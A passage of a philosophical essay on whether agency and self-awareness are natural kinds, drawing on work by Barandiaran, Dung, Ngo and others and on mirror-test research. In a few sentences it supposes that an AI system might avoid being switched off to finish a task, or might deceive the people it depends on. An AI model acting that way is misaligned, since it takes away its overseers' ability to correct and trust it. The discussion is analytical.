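The same experiment raises a problem, because the furry object wasn't an agent. Adults make similar mistakes. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box, and most viewers described the shapes as chasing and bullying each other. Sims replies that a mechanism that over-attributes agency can still refer to agents, because the cases it gets right can fix the reference. Similarly, a prospector who sometimes mistakes pyrite for gold can still use "gold" to mean gold.

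But the reply works only if something makes some attributions right. For gold, it is the structure that most samples share. An infant's samples are her parents, her brother and perhaps a cat. They all pursue goals, but they are also all animals with nervous systems, and the idea of direct reference doesn't determine which of these shared natures the concept refers to. A machine could be an agent if the concept refers to a way of being organised, but not if it refers to a kind of animal, just as Putnam's XYZ could not be water. Sims leaves this question to the relevant sciences, so his argument cannot establish whether agency extends to machines.

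He adds that viewers of the film are right in a derivative sense, since an agent made it. Someone could say the same about a chatbot. A user who senses a mind behind the text may be detecting the people whose writing the model learned from.

Sims supports the second premise by considering three ways the infant's concept might be related to the adult's and ruling out all but continuity. He compares this continuity to the way one person can pick up a name from another and use it to refer to the same thing. Still, adults seem to have added conditions of their own. An infant's mechanism would presumably respond to a sleepwalker, but many adults would deny that the sleepwalker is acting. Either the adult concept has come to differ from the infant's, or adults use "agent" in more than one sense.

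Even if both premises are true, agency might not be a single kind. People learned the word "jade" from samples too, and the samples turned out to include two different minerals. Sims gives us a reason to look for what agents have in common, but doesn't guarantee that we will find one thing.

Shaun Nichols makes a similar but distinct claim. He argues that people think of agents with minds as having an essence. In a survey on essences in general, he asked 36 people to rate, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7, whether an unnamed trait was the essence of a raccoon. They gave an average of 6.58 to a trait that all raccoons and no other animals have, 4.0 to one that most raccoons and no other animals have, and 2.69 to one that all raccoons share with all skunks. So people look for a factor that is shared by the members of a category and unique to them. Nichols thinks we learn the concept of an agent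 in this way. Because agents are so varied, no particular trait fits, and we assume a hidden essence without knowing what it is.

This explains why people believe agency has an essence, but it would explain the belief equally well if agency had none. People have also attributed essences to races. Nichols does mention that children infer less from learning that something is an animal than from learning that it is a dog, which bears on projectibility. If "agent" covers bacteria, people and programs, we should expect it to support fewer predictions than "human" does.

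### Free action and general problem-solving

The philosopher Oisin Deery argues that free actions are a natural kind in Boyd's sense, a cluster of properties held together by causes. He starts from clear cases, which are examples of the most sophisticated goal-directed behaviour that humans typically show, and for which we often hold people responsible. Other actions are free if they have enough of the features that explain the clear cases. On this view, people can often act freely even if they are badly wrong about what free action is, for instance by thinking that it must lack ordinary causes, just as gold existed when chemists were wrong about it.

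Deery borrows a comparison from William James. Iron filings move straight towards a magnet, as Romeo does towards Juliet. If a card blocks their way, the filings just press against it, but if a wall blocks Romeo's, he finds a way over it. Deery and Eddy Nahmias explain such differences by how reliably a system's decisions lead to its goal when circumstances change. This reliability comes in degrees, like the persistence and plasticity that Lee and McShea measure.

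His argument assumes that agents are a natural kind, so it can't also be evidence that they are. It does show what such evidence would look like. Reasoning about what to do, endorsing a choice on reflection and resisting temptation would have to vary together, and something would have to explain why. In humans, a shared brain structure and upbringing might explain it. Machines lack these causes, so free human action could be a kind even if no kind includes both human and artificial agents.

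The case that agency is one kind would be stronger if it had a cause that machines could share. Wentworth's hypothesis that different learners converge on the same abstractions suggests one, and Thane Ruthenis took up the idea in a 2022 forum post called "Agency As a Natural Abstraction". Suppose a program has learned separate tricks for chess, mazes and delivery routes. In each task it has to predict the results of its options and compare them with its goal. If it learns that procedure once, it can reuse it for every task and store less. One could then argue that any learner with limited memory and varied tasks would benefit from learning the same procedure.

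This would give agency something like a computational essence and explain why systems of different origins share it. But learners don't always prefer the general procedure. Habit is quicker when circumstances are stable, and Adams's rats acted from habit after heavy training. Having the concept of an agent is also different from being one. A model that predicts human writing will need to represent agents, because people write about them and are agents themselves, but that does not mean the model plans anything.

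### Systems that keep themselves going

Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed in 2009 that something is an agent if and only if it meets three conditions. They had compared definitions from philosophy, robotics and other fields and found a common idea, "a system doing something by itself according to some goals or norms". *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) explains the three conditions with the example of a bacterium in a sugar gradient.

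The first condition is individuality, which means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. The bacterium does this because its metabolism makes its parts, including its membrane. The second is normativity, which means that things can go well or badly for the system by its own standards. Sugar is good for the bacterium because it maintains the bacterium's self-production, and poison is bad because it disrupts it. The third is interactional asymmetry, which means that the system must itself be the source of what it does. The bacterium meets this condition when it swims towards the sugar, but not when a current carries it there. Similarly, a patient isn't acting when a nurse does everything the patient needs.

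This account has an advantage over a plain list of features, because each condition helps to explain the others. By making itself, the bacterium gives itself needs. Those needs determine which movements count as successful, and successful movements bring in the sugar it uses to keep making itself. Boyd allowed the properties in a cluster to support each other in this way, although Barandiaran and his co-authors treat their conditions as strictly necessary.

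Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that a language model is not an autonomous agent. It depends on people and data centres to produce and maintain it. Its standards come from the error measure its developers used in training, and nothing is at stake for it if it fails. They grant that models can often find mistakes in their own earlier answers, but say models do this only when asked. The third condition is less clear-cut. A plain chatbot reacts to a prompt and keeps no trace of it except the text. When developers give a model external memory and let it write plans that guide its later steps, more of what happens originates in the model.

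Others have applied much the same conditions less strictly. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026), a report on a symposium in Montreal, describes a talk by Clémence Bergerot, who works on reinforcement learning. She found rudimentary forms of all three conditions in programs trained by this method. Such a program has a boundary with its environment, influences that environment and pursues rewards, though its designers chose both the boundary and the rewards. She concluded that current systems have agency in a limited sense and to varying degrees.

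The strict reading is also harder to maintain when applied to people. A hunger striker acts against her own metabolic needs. Barandiaran and Almendros can explain this because they hold that a person is also a self-sustaining network of habits, with standards that go beyond survival. For example, someone who thinks of himself as a philosopher cares about getting an argument right. But if a network of habits can be an individual in the required sense, metabolism isn't necessary, and a program that continually rebuilt its own memories and routines might qualify to some degree.

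As a natural kind, the self-maintaining system supports a modest range of inductive inferences. We can expect any member to seek what keeps it going and avoid what would destroy it. We cannot conclude that a system outside the kind will be indifferent to being switched off, since a program pursuing a long task might avoid being switched off in order to finish the task.

At the same symposium, Barandiaran described current AI as intelligence without agency. The philosopher Luciano Floridi has described such systems as agency without intelligence. By "agency" Floridi means the ability to do things without outside control, whereas Barandiaran means the self-maintenance of living things. Each could accept everything the other says about how the systems work, so they seem to disagree mostly about which property to call "agency".

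### Five abilities instead of one

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung proposes describing a system along five dimensions instead of asking whether it is an agent. Goal-directedness at the minimal level means only that the intentional stance helps us predict the system, while the higher level requires the system to compare the expected results of its actions. Autonomy is the ability to start behaving without a prompt and, at higher levels, to learn behaviour that no designer built in. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without others' help. Planning is choosing steps for what they make possible later, and requires the system to have learned that some steps are useful in this way. Intentionality is acting for reasons, which a system can do if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and revise them.

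The table applies these definitions to three cases, most of which Dung discusses himself.

| Dimension | Bacterium | Chess engine | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal: seeks sugar, avoids poison | Minimal, or higher if it compares predicted positions | High, though people also act from habit |
| Autonomy | Minimal: moves without a prompt | None if it waits for someone to start each game | High |
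| Efficacy | Affects its surroundings unaided | Low on a digital board, none if a person moves the pieces | High, except in people who cannot move |
| Planning | None | Some if it learned from playing, none if programmers wrote it all | High |
| Intentionality | None | None | High |

Dung counts one system as more of an agent than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. A human is therefore more of an agent than a bacterium or a chess engine. The bacterium and the engine can't be ranked, because the bacterium has more autonomy and efficacy and the engine may be better at planning.

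The entry for planning is odd because it combines how far ahead a system looks with how it acquired that ability, and these can vary independently. A game-playing engine that searches twenty moves ahead gets no credit for planning if programmers wrote its search and its method of scoring positions. Dung follows Butlin in requiring learning because he thinks hard-wired behaviour lacks the flexibility agency needs. But a hand-written engine can find a good plan in a new position, and an opponent trying to predict its next move has no reason to care where its skill came from.

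He argues that goal-directedness is basic and that a system without it isn't an agent at all. A robot that moved entirely at random might start itself up and knock things over, but it would have no purpose in doing so. The other four dimensions are conceptually independent, so a system could in principle be high on any combination of them and low on the rest.

This independence doesn't prove that agency is more than one kind, because conceptually independent properties can still occur together, as having four legs and eating plants do in horses. Dung's own examples suggest that the dimensions of agency occur together in living things but not always in artificial systems. All living things have at least a little goal-directedness, autonomy and efficacy. Natural selection keeps the three together, since an organism that could not start moving by itself or affect its surroundings would soon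 die. No similar pressure forces engineers to build all three into an artificial system. Dung thinks, for example, that a language model that only produces text has the goal of predicting text accurately but lacks autonomy and efficacy.

For practical purposes, it is often more useful to know where a system falls on each dimension than whether it is called an "agent". A system that does nothing until prompted cannot keep gathering resources on its own unobserved. If a system can affect the world only through people, they can stop helping it. Dung adds that such a system might still deceive the people it depends on, or find ways to depend on them less.

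The philosopher Jeff Sebo divides agency into levels. As Facal summarises his talk at the symposium, minimal agency consists of goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and adaptive autonomy. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions. Rational agency adds the ability to assess those beliefs and desires and revise them for reasons. Sebo thinks intentional and rational agency matter more for moral status and responsibility, and that we should ask which capacities a system has rather than whether it is "really" an agent. He also warns against holding AI to stricter standards than humans, whose goals come partly from biology and upbringing.

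Each level adds to the one below, so the scheme implies that nothing has a higher level without the lower ones. That seems true of animals, which pursued simple goals long before any of them could reflect. Dung's scheme allows more combinations. Suppose a program can criticise the reasons it has given and change its conclusion, but never adapts its behaviour to keep anything going. It would have part of rational agency and lack part of minimal agency. If such programs exist, the levels describe the order in which these abilities evolved, which engineers need not follow.

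### A kind whose nature stays open

Some philosophers try to derive moral principles from the nature of agency. For example, if every agent must aim to understand itself, then nobody who acts can avoid that aim. This argument works only if agency has a definite nature. Elijah Millgram denies that it has one, and thinks that "agent" and "action" are like Wittgenstein's "game". He argues that there are exceptions to every interesting claim about what all actions have in common.

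In *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency*, Walden (2018) doubts that these failures show much, since philosophers may not have found the right account yet. Past failures would make future ones likely only if attempts to define agency were alike enough to reason from one to the next, which is doubtful if agents are as varied as Millgram says. We can be more confident that there is no single account of games, because people invented them and there is no reason to expect them to have a hidden nature.

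Millgram also compares agency with computer programming. Structured programming was an invention, and it would be silly to argue that all programs must by nature be structured. The ways people organise their actions may be inventions too. Millgram contrasts humans with an imaginary creature he calls Piltdown Man, which is born with a library of ways to live. It becomes a fisherman if it lives on the coast or a yak herder if it lives in the mountains, and it never changes again. Humans can swap one way of living for another and invent new ones, such as being a comics inker or a helicopter gunner.

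Walden notices that this argument undermines itself if it goes too far, because saying that human agents have no fixed nature since they can reprogram themselves is already a description of their nature. He concludes that agency has a nature, but that this nature, like the nature of art, is permanently open to dispute. An artist must do something new, but if it is too strange for any possible audience to recognise as art, it isn't art. Similarly, someone who invents a new way of living needs others to recognise it. Nobody can be a professor of French without students and colleagues who treat her as one. Each invention is a proposal about what agents can be, which other people may accept or reject.

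This indeterminacy is different from vagueness, since even the central cases are open to dispute. But Walden's examples seem to show only that ways of living are open to dispute. Chess players have been inventing openings for centuries without making it unclear what chess is. If humans share the ability to change how they live, that ability could be definite, and psychologists could study what produces it. Walden is also discussing human agency, and he contrasts it with that of squirrels, which zoologists can describe. His argument therefore gives no reason to think that simpler forms of agency are indeterminate.

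### Whether the category does any work

Some biologists and philosophers hold that every organism is an agent, and that biology needs this idea to explain how organisms develop and evolve. In 2025 James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne argued that this idea has not led to a research programme. In their view, feedback mechanisms that evolved by natural selection explain the same phenomena better. A biologist who knows how a bacterium's receptors control its tumbling can predict its path, and learns nothing more about the path from being told that the bacterium is an agent.

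This is a strong objection to treating agency as an extra cause alongside the mechanisms. It is a weaker objection to using the word "agency" to group different mechanisms that have similar effects, as "predator" does. But for agency to be a kind, those mechanisms would have to share something besides their effects.

S. J. Beard, who studies existential risk, reaches a similar conclusion about AI. Beard compares agency with personal identity as the philosopher Derek Parfit understood it. Parfit thought that once we know all the facts about how someone's memories and character continue over time, there is no further fact about whether he is the same person. Beard thinks "agent" likewise summarises many facts about how a system makes and carries out decisions. The summary works well enough for humans, but may mislead us about systems where those facts differ.

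Beard particularly worries about the assumption that agency has an ideal form towards which real agents develop. In AI safety this ideal is usually the utility maximiser, which gives every outcome a number and picks the action with the highest expected total. A well-known argument for the ideal is that anyone who falls short of it can be exploited. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. If he has tea, a trader can charge him a penny to swap it for juice, another to swap the juice for coffee, and a third to swap the coffee for tea. He then has tea again, but three pence less.

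The argument does not cover someone who has no preference between some options. A woman may prefer being a good writer to being a bad one, but be unable to rank either against being a lawyer. If she switched between careers whenever she had no objection, she could go from good writer to lawyer to bad writer and end up worse off. She can avoid this by switching only when she prefers the new career, without having to rank writing against practising law. This policy could be described as maximising something, but so could almost any behaviour.

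One of several people who replied to Beard asked which notion of a natural kind was at issue. If a kind is any category that is useful in science, agency is as good a kind as many others in biology. He added that utility maximisation belongs to the theory of rationality, and that one can explain agency without mentioning it. This seems right. Beard has shown that utility maximisation isn't the essence of agency, but agents could still be a cluster with no such essence.

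Beard replied that a natural kind should have a clear boundary or be a clear property that things have to some degree, and conceded that what seems clear to us depends partly on our interests. Another reply, in support of Beard, was that textbooks, economists and moral philosophers use "agent" for different sets of traits, and that something can be an agent in one sense but not another. A third reply was that evolution and reinforcement learning make agency a natural concept, at least for organisms that move, sense and handle things. This last reply deserves the most attention because it proposes a cause. If selection favours the same traits wherever systems have to get things done, those traits should occur together even in systems that have nothing else in common.

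### What could hold the traits together

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo proposed a list of such traits as a starting point for analysing the goal-directed agency that matters for AI risk. A highly agentic system is self-aware, meaning that it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. It plans by considering many possible sequences of actions, and chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes, which Ngo calls consequentialism. Its choices take account of effects that are large or far in the future, which he calls scale. It is coherent, meaning that the whole system works towards the plan it has chosen, and flexible enough to change the plan when circumstances change.

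Each trait comes in degrees, and a system counts as an agent if it has most of them to a high degree. A calculator probably has none. A satellite navigator has a little consequentialism, since it chooses routes partly by expected congestion. Most animals have self-awareness, consequentialism and coherence to varying degrees.

This has the form of a cluster account, but to be a cluster in Boyd's sense, the six traits would need causes that keep them together. Some of them seem to support each other. Considering many plans is pointless without a way to choose between them, and choosing a long plan is pointless if the system abandons it after a minute or can't repair it when something goes wrong. This is a reason to expect planning, consequentialism, coherence and flexibility to develop together.

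Scale is less closely tied to the other traits on Ngo's list. Ngo remarks that someone who wants a coffee could order ten to be surer that one arrives. This never occurs to most people, because they think of the goal as applying in ordinary circumstances. An excellent planner could have only goals of this sort. One commenter on Ngo's list compared a system that tries to prove a theorem by thinking about it with one that first turns the galaxy into a computer. The commenter thought that both might have the same goal and that the second had more agency. Ngo's answer suggests that they have different goals, because a goal includes the circumstances in which the system applies it. If he is right, making a system better at planning need not increase the scale of its goals.

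Training could also keep the traits together. Ngo doubts that agency appears automatically in any sufficiently intelligent system. The human visual system does very complicated work without pursuing much of anything, and he can imagine a language model that answers questions no human can answer yet has none of the six traits. He thinks systems acquire the traits when training selects for them, as it would in a complex environment that rewards looking further ahead, especially if systems compete. Companies also have a reason to train systems this way, because a system that can run a business is worth more than one that only answers questions about business. In that case, the cluster would exist among systems trained this way, but we could not infer that systems trained differently would have it too.

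Engineers can also assemble the traits one at a time. Barandiaran and Almendros list the additions developers use to turn language models into "agents", including memory outside the model, prompts that make it write a plan first, a step in which it checks its own output, and access to tools such as a web browser. A developer can remove the browser and keep the planning. If the additions usually come together, that is because customers want all of them, much as cars usually have both radios and heaters. Someone who learned that a car had a radio could fairly safely infer that it had a heater, but the inference would fail as soon as a manufacturer decided to sell them separately.

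Finally, a language model may pick up the traits from human writing, which describes people who plan, persist and talk about themselves. The traits would then occur together in the model's text because they occur together in people, whether or not they depend on each other inside the model. We could expect them to stay together in situations like those people write about, but in unfamiliar situations one trait might continue without the others.

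Self-awareness is the hardest of the six to place. A chess engine needs no information about itself, because the rules determine what each move does. A robot crossing a room needs information about how far it can reach and how long its battery will last, so a system that plans in the open world benefits from representing its own abilities. But it need not represent them as its own. Suppose a program runs on one of ten warehouse robots and directs all ten. It could plan well, and send unit 7 to the charger when a fifth of its charge is left, without representing unit 7 as the robot it runs on.

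## Whether self-awareness is one capacity or several

The philosopher John Perry once had information about himself without realising that it was about him, much like the program that directs the warehouse robots. In a supermarket, he noticed a trail of sugar on the floor and followed it round a tall counter, hoping to tell the shopper with the torn sack that he was making a mess. The trail got thicker each time round, but Perry never caught up with anyone, and eventually he realised that the torn sack was in his own trolley.

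John Perry was chasing a shopper with a torn sack, who he knew was making a mess. He stopped only when he thought "I am making a mess", and he argued that no thought without "I" could have taken its place. Even "John Perry is making a mess" would have stopped him only if he also believed that he was John Perry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* (2017) describes an objection by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who think such cases reveal nothing special about "I". A man meeting Jones at the airport won't wave at a passenger until he believes that the passenger is Jones, and the belief he lacks is about Jones, not himself. But the man also needs to know where Jones is in relation to himself to know which way to wave. Even if Cappelen and Dever are right about "I", people act differently once they recognise that information is about themselves.

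Correct use of "I" is weaker evidence of this recognition than it seems. Elizabeth Anscombe imagined people who each have a different letter from B to Z printed on their chest and the letter A on the inside of their wrists. They use "A" to report their own actions and the other letters to report everyone else's. Each speaker's "A" refers to that speaker, just as "I" would. But they might report A's actions as they would anyone's, without thinking of those actions as their own.

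### Tests for the other candidates

Several other abilities are called self-awareness, including the perception of one's own body. In the rubber-hand illusion, an experimenter hides a volunteer's hand, places a rubber hand in view and strokes both with brushes at the same time. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that volunteers reliably feel the touch on the rubber hand, so an experimenter can change what volunteers experience as part of their bodies.

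People can normally feel their own bodies without working out whose body they are feeling. Wittgenstein pointed out that someone lying in a tangle of bodies might see a broken arm and wrongly think it was hers, but if she feels a pain, it makes no sense for her to wonder whether the pain is hers. Recognising oneself in a mirror is more like seeing the arm, because one has to identify the person in view. In the usual test, which the psychologist Gordon Gallup published in 1970, an experimenter secretly marks the subject's face and watches whether the subject touches the mark after seeing it in a mirror.

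Another candidate is knowing how much one knows. Psychologists look for this in animals by allowing them to decline a question. Suppose a monkey has to classify patterns of dots as dense or sparse. It earns ten pellets for a right answer, none for a wrong one and seven for opting out, so it does best to answer only when its chance of being right is above 70 per cent. Some researchers conclude from such tests that dolphins, several primates, a few birds and children from about the age of four have this ability. Sceptics reply that the monkey may have learned to treat patterns of middling density as a third category, for which opting out earns the most pellets on average. It could do that without any information about its own uncertainty.

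Remembering one's past is different from knowing facts about it. A woman can know where and when she was born without remembering her birth. Scrub jays retain information about what food they stored, where and when, but that could be factual knowledge too. One way to test children is to ask how they know something. Most three-year-olds can remember what an experimenter has just told or shown them, but they are unreliable about whether they heard or saw it. The psychologist Endel Tulving argued that only humans can mentally return to a past event, and only from about the age of four.

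Finally, people know what they are like. Psychologists ask people to rate how well words such as "polite" describe them, then compare these ratings with ones the same people give later, or with a relative's ratings of them.

### Neisser's five kinds and Gallagher's pattern

In 1988 the psychologist Ulric Neisser divided self-knowledge into five kinds according to the information it depends on. The ecological self is the body as a person perceives it among the objects around her. The interpersonal self is the person engaging with someone else, as when a baby and her father smile at each other. The extended self is the person she remembers having been and expects to be. The private self is the person whose experiences nobody else can have. The conceptual self is what she believes about herself, including what her traits and social roles are. Neisser thought that the five develop at different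 times and that different disorders affect them. He thought we seldom notice the differences because the information we receive connects them.

Perry could have reached the thought that he was making a mess by looking down at his trolley, by remembering that he had picked up some sugar, or by being told by another shopper, so the thought doesn't belong to any one of these kinds. Several sources of information about oneself may therefore all inform a single concept of oneself.

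*A Pattern Theory of Self* (Gallagher, 2013) lists eight aspects of a self. They range from an organism's basic ability to distinguish itself from everything else to its temperament, relationships, memory, life story, possessions and culture. In this theory, a self is a pattern that includes enough of these aspects, and different selves have different patterns. Some people with schizophrenia lose the sense that they cause their own actions but still experience their bodies as theirs. Someone with Alzheimer's disease may forget much of her life while her bodily experience, family and home continue to support her identity. Gallagher describes such losses as changes to a self rather than the end of it.

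Gallagher calls the self a "cluster concept", which could mean that selves share overlapping features, as Wittgenstein said of games, or that causal connections keep their features together, as in Boyd's account of natural kinds. He offers his list of aspects as a framework for more specific theories, and leaves others to decide how many aspects are enough and whether any are essential. Some aspects affect others: a person's sense of controlling her actions depends on how her body moves, how she deliberates and what other people expect of her. For the self to be a cluster in Boyd's sense, such influences would have to connect most of the list, but owning a house, for example, does not seem to improve a person's memory of her childhood.

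Georg Northoff and his colleagues have proposed that areas along the midline of the brain might be a common cause of several of the aspects. They found that these areas are active when people judge whether a word such as "polite" describes them, and during many other tasks that involve the self. Dorothée Legrand and Perrine Ruby objected that the same areas are active when people think about other people's minds, so the areas may contribute something more general, such as inference or recall. Gallagher also cites evidence that basic self-awareness can survive damage to important parts of this region. The midline areas therefore do not seem to be a common cause of the whole pattern.

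In *A Narrative Pattern-Theory of the Self*, Leuenberger argues that when people tell a story about their lives, the story organises the other aspects of the self. A man who looks back on his punk-rock phase connects his clothes, friends and opinions from that time. The story also influences what he does. If he doesn't see himself as an artist, he won't look for galleries to exhibit his work, and if he realises that his back pain makes him snap at his friends, he can try to stop. In *Defending the narrative self*, Schechtman (2026) similarly holds that learning to narrate our lives gives us a range of mental and social abilities.

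A life story is the sort of cause Boyd's theory requires, since it can bring someone's plans, habits and relationships into line with one another. But Leuenberger claims this only for selves that narrate, and says that some do not. An eighteen-month-old who has just begun to recognise herself in a mirror cannot yet tell the story of her life. Narrative may strengthen the connections between abilities a child already has, but it can't explain why the earliest abilities appear together.

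Gallagher's list as a whole looks more like a family resemblance that contains some smaller causal clusters. The abilities that psychologists can test in young children are a better place to look for one of these clusters.

### What appears together in the second year

In Western countries, about half of children pass the mirror test by 18 months and almost all by 24 months. In *Development of Self-Recognition, Personal Pronoun Use, and Pretend Play*, Lewis and Ramsay (2004) examined whether other abilities appear at the same time. They tested the same 66 children at 15, 18 and 21 months. Children who recognised themselves in the mirror used more personal pronouns, such as "me" and "mine", than those who did not. They also showed more advanced pretend play, such as using a banana as a telephone. Lewis and Ramsay concluded that children form an idea of "me" around the middle of the second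 year.

Toddlers get better at almost everything as they grow, so a correlation of this sort could reflect general maturation. *Self-representation and brain development* compared the same three measures with brain scans of fifteen children between 15 and 30 months old. Once the researchers allowed for age, the children's scores were related only to the maturity of the left temporo-parietal junction, an area towards the side and back of the brain, and not to that of the medial frontal cortex, which is part of Northoff's midline system. This suggests a more specific cause than overall growth, though fifteen children is a very small sample.

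Comparing children of the same age gives better evidence. Adults tend to remember information better when it relates to them. For instance, *The self-reference memory bias is preceded by an other-reference bias in infancy* mentions that people can usually name more celebrities who share their first name than celebrities with another, equally familiar name. Southgate (2026), in *How does the developing mind construct a self?*, reports a similar bias in 18-month-olds who pass the mirror test. They remember objects better if an experimenter has assigned the objects to them, whereas 18-month-olds who fail the test better remember objects assigned to someone else. Those who pass also show signs of conflict when their own view of a situation differs from another person's. The two groups did not differ on other measures of cognitive development, so those who passed were apparently not just more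 advanced in general.

The new abilities appear at different times. *Variability in the early development of visual self-recognition* (2004) describes a study of ten toddlers assessed every two weeks from 15 to 23 months, and a larger group assessed once each. Children generally recognised themselves in a mirror first, then used personal pronouns, and later recognised themselves in photographs. The ability to find a toy from its reflection had no fixed place in this sequence, which suggests that recognising oneself in a mirror takes more than learning how mirrors work.

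Children can recognise themselves in a live mirror about two years before they can connect a film of themselves from a few minutes ago with how they are now. In *A longitudinal study of the emerging self*, Kristen-Antonow, Sodian and colleagues (2015) followed 89 children from nine months to four years, though some dropped out. The best predictor of success with the delayed film at four was how the children had responded at twelve months to an adult who imitated them. Mirror recognition at 24 months and verbal intelligence each added a little to the prediction.

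The two forms of self-recognition are therefore related, but much too weakly to be a single ability. It is also unclear how much we can learn about the self from the delayed test, because young children have trouble connecting a film to the present even when it shows a surprising object hidden in the room.

### What amnesia leaves intact

Adults can lose one form of self-awareness and keep others. After a motorcycle accident, a Canadian man known as K.C. could not remember a single event from his life, yet he seemed otherwise self-aware. The accident had also changed his personality. When Tulving asked him to rate his own traits, his answers agreed with his mother's description of his personality after the accident, not before it. He had somehow learned what he was like without being able to recall anything he had done.

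In 1996 Stanley Klein and his colleagues described a student, W.J., who had lost about six months of memories in a fall, including those of her first months at college. They asked her to rate what she had been like at college, once while she had amnesia and again after her memories returned. Her two sets of ratings correlated at 0.74, compared with 0.78 for healthy students who rated themselves twice. Klein's group later studied D.B., an elderly man who could not recall any event from his life. His ratings of his own traits agreed well with his daughter's ratings of him, but he could not rate her traits accurately, so he was probably not just guessing what most people are like.

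These cases show that people can know their own traits without access to the episodes that reveal them. There are few patients, but one clear case is enough to show that one ability can survive without another.

Southgate points out that adult cases may mislead us about development. Children may need memories of particular events to connect themselves at different times and so form a concept of themselves, but they may no longer need those memories once they have the concept. Klein's patients show that trait knowledge can survive the loss of such memories, but not that it could have developed without them.

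### Apes, fish and children at the mirror

Gallup began his 1970 experiment by giving chimpanzees a mirror for ten days. At first they behaved as though the reflection were another chimpanzee. Later they used it to groom parts of their bodies that they could not otherwise see. He then anaesthetised them and put red dye on their faces where they could not see it directly and would not feel or smell it. After waking, they rarely touched the marks until they saw themselves in the mirror. The monkeys he tested did not pass the test. Researchers have since reported that orangutans, dolphins and some elephants have passed it.

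Gallup regarded passing the mirror test as a sign of self-consciousness. Cecilia Heyes replied in 1994 that, to pass, an animal needs only to distinguish a new source of information about its body from other things it sees, and to use that information to guide its movements. A driver who parks using a rear-view camera does something similar, without necessarily reflecting on herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this interpretation has trouble explaining why children who pass are also more likely to show embarrassment.

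Kristen-Antonow and colleagues describe an experiment that counts against an even simpler explanation, that children match movements in the mirror to movements they can feel. Two-year-olds wearing unfamiliar trousers could find marks on their legs in a mirror if they had seen the trousers for thirty seconds beforehand, but had difficulty if they had not. If they had only been matching movements, seeing the trousers first should not have mattered. They seem to have compared the reflection with an expectation of how they looked, which they could update very quickly.

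In 2019 Masanori Kohda and his colleagues reported that cleaner wrasse, which eat parasites off other fish, could pass the mirror test. The researchers injected a brown mark under the skin of the throat, where a wrasse can see it only in a mirror. Three of the four fish they tested scraped their throats after looking at their reflections, but not when the mark was transparent or there was no mirror. In later tests, the fish ignored blue and green marks. A brown spot looks more like a parasite, so perhaps the wrasse recognise themselves but don't care about other marks. Or they may have a specialised response to anything that looks like a parasite, which may require much less than a concept of oneself.

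In a commentary on the fish experiment, the primatologist Frans de Waal argued against using the mirror test to divide animals into those that are self-aware and those that are not. He thought self-awareness more likely evolved in layers than appeared all at once in a few species. Capuchin monkeys, for example, fail the test but do not treat their reflections as strangers. Rhesus monkeys usually fail too, but some passed after weeks of training to connect what they saw in a mirror with what they felt on their skin.

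De Waal's gradualism makes sense of these intermediate cases, but they may not all fit on a single scale. If self-awareness came in layers that each depended on the one below, damage to a lower layer should also affect those above it. *How to grow a self* discusses two cases in which patients had difficulty with their own bodies when they looked at them directly, but not when they saw them in a mirror. Perceiving one's own body seems more basic than recognising a reflection, so on a strict layered view these patients should have had trouble with the mirror too. Two cases are only preliminary evidence, but they suggest that self-awareness varies in several respects, not just in amount.

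Failing the test may also mean little. In 2011 Tanya Broesch and her colleagues reported that almost none of the Kenyan children they tested removed the mark, though some were as old as six. It is hard to believe that these children had no concept of themselves. They may have thought that the experimenter had put the mark there and that they ought to leave it alone.

### What could hold the human abilities together

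General maturation probably contributes to the changes in the second year, but it doesn't explain why 18-month-olds who pass the mirror test differ in what they remember from others of the same age who do equally well on other measures. The fact that these abilities appear at about the same age can't explain this difference either, or why a child who has one of them early tends to have the others early too.

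The cause might still be broader than self-awareness. A child who pretends that a banana is a telephone has to keep track of both what the banana is and what it stands for. Recognising her reflection may similarly require her to combine a representation of herself in the room with one of the child in the mirror. Some psychologists think that this general skill is what develops in the second year. That would explain why pretend play, which need not be about oneself, improves along with mirror recognition. It does less to explain why a child would begin to remember her own objects better than other objects, which suggests that she has also acquired something specific to the self.

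Southgate proposes a mechanism for this more specific change. When an adult looks a baby in the eye, the baby's heart rate changes, and the baby comes to associate eye contact with a feeling in its own body. By the end of the first year, babies also expect that when people look, they are looking at something. A baby who sees an adult looking straight at it therefore expects the look to have a target, and treats the bodily feeling it associates with eye contact as that target. This gives the baby its first, very sparse concept of itself as a thing that others can perceive.

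She cites a finding that the amount of mutual eye contact at three months predicted mirror recognition at 18 to 20 months. In some cultures where parents and babies spend less time face to face, children also pass the mirror test later. But these children may differ in how they respond to a mark, as the Kenyan children perhaps did, and parents who make more eye contact may also do other things differently. Nobody has yet shown that the heartbeat has the role she gives it.

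The evidence best fits a cause that makes several abilities possible within a few months of each other. That cause may be a first concept of oneself or a more general skill that the concept depends on. The evidence does not support a single mechanism behind everything called self-awareness. Babies perceive their own bodies before these abilities appear, most children cannot reliably say how they know something until two years afterwards, and adults can lose their memories and still know their own traits. Human self-awareness is therefore better understood as several capacities that partly share a developmental origin.

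That origin also limits what we can infer from any one of them. A Western toddler who touches the mark on her face will probably soon say "me", if she doesn't already, because she is developing in much the same way as the children in these experiments. A cleaner wrasse that scrapes its throat gives us no similar reason to expect that it remembers its past, and a language model that says "I" fluently has not gone through that development.

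## What each view predicts about a crossing point in AI systems

Suppose a company trains ten generations of a model, and researchers give every generation the same five tests, one for each of five marks of agency. They check whether the model changes course when its goal loses its value, adapts when its actions begin to have different effects, returns to a task after an interruption, takes early steps for the sake of later ones, and starts work without a prompt. The crossing point for each mark is the first generation that passes its test. The rival views of kinds predict different patterns of crossing points. Researchers could test for self-awareness in a similar way.

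### An essence that is present or absent

If agency has a discrete essence, every system either has it or lacks it. Since the essence produces the marks of agency, those marks should appear together and abruptly. The first six generations might fail all five tests and the seventh pass them all. Developers usually save copies of a model during training, so they could look for the earliest copy of the seventh-generation model that passes and call it the first agent.

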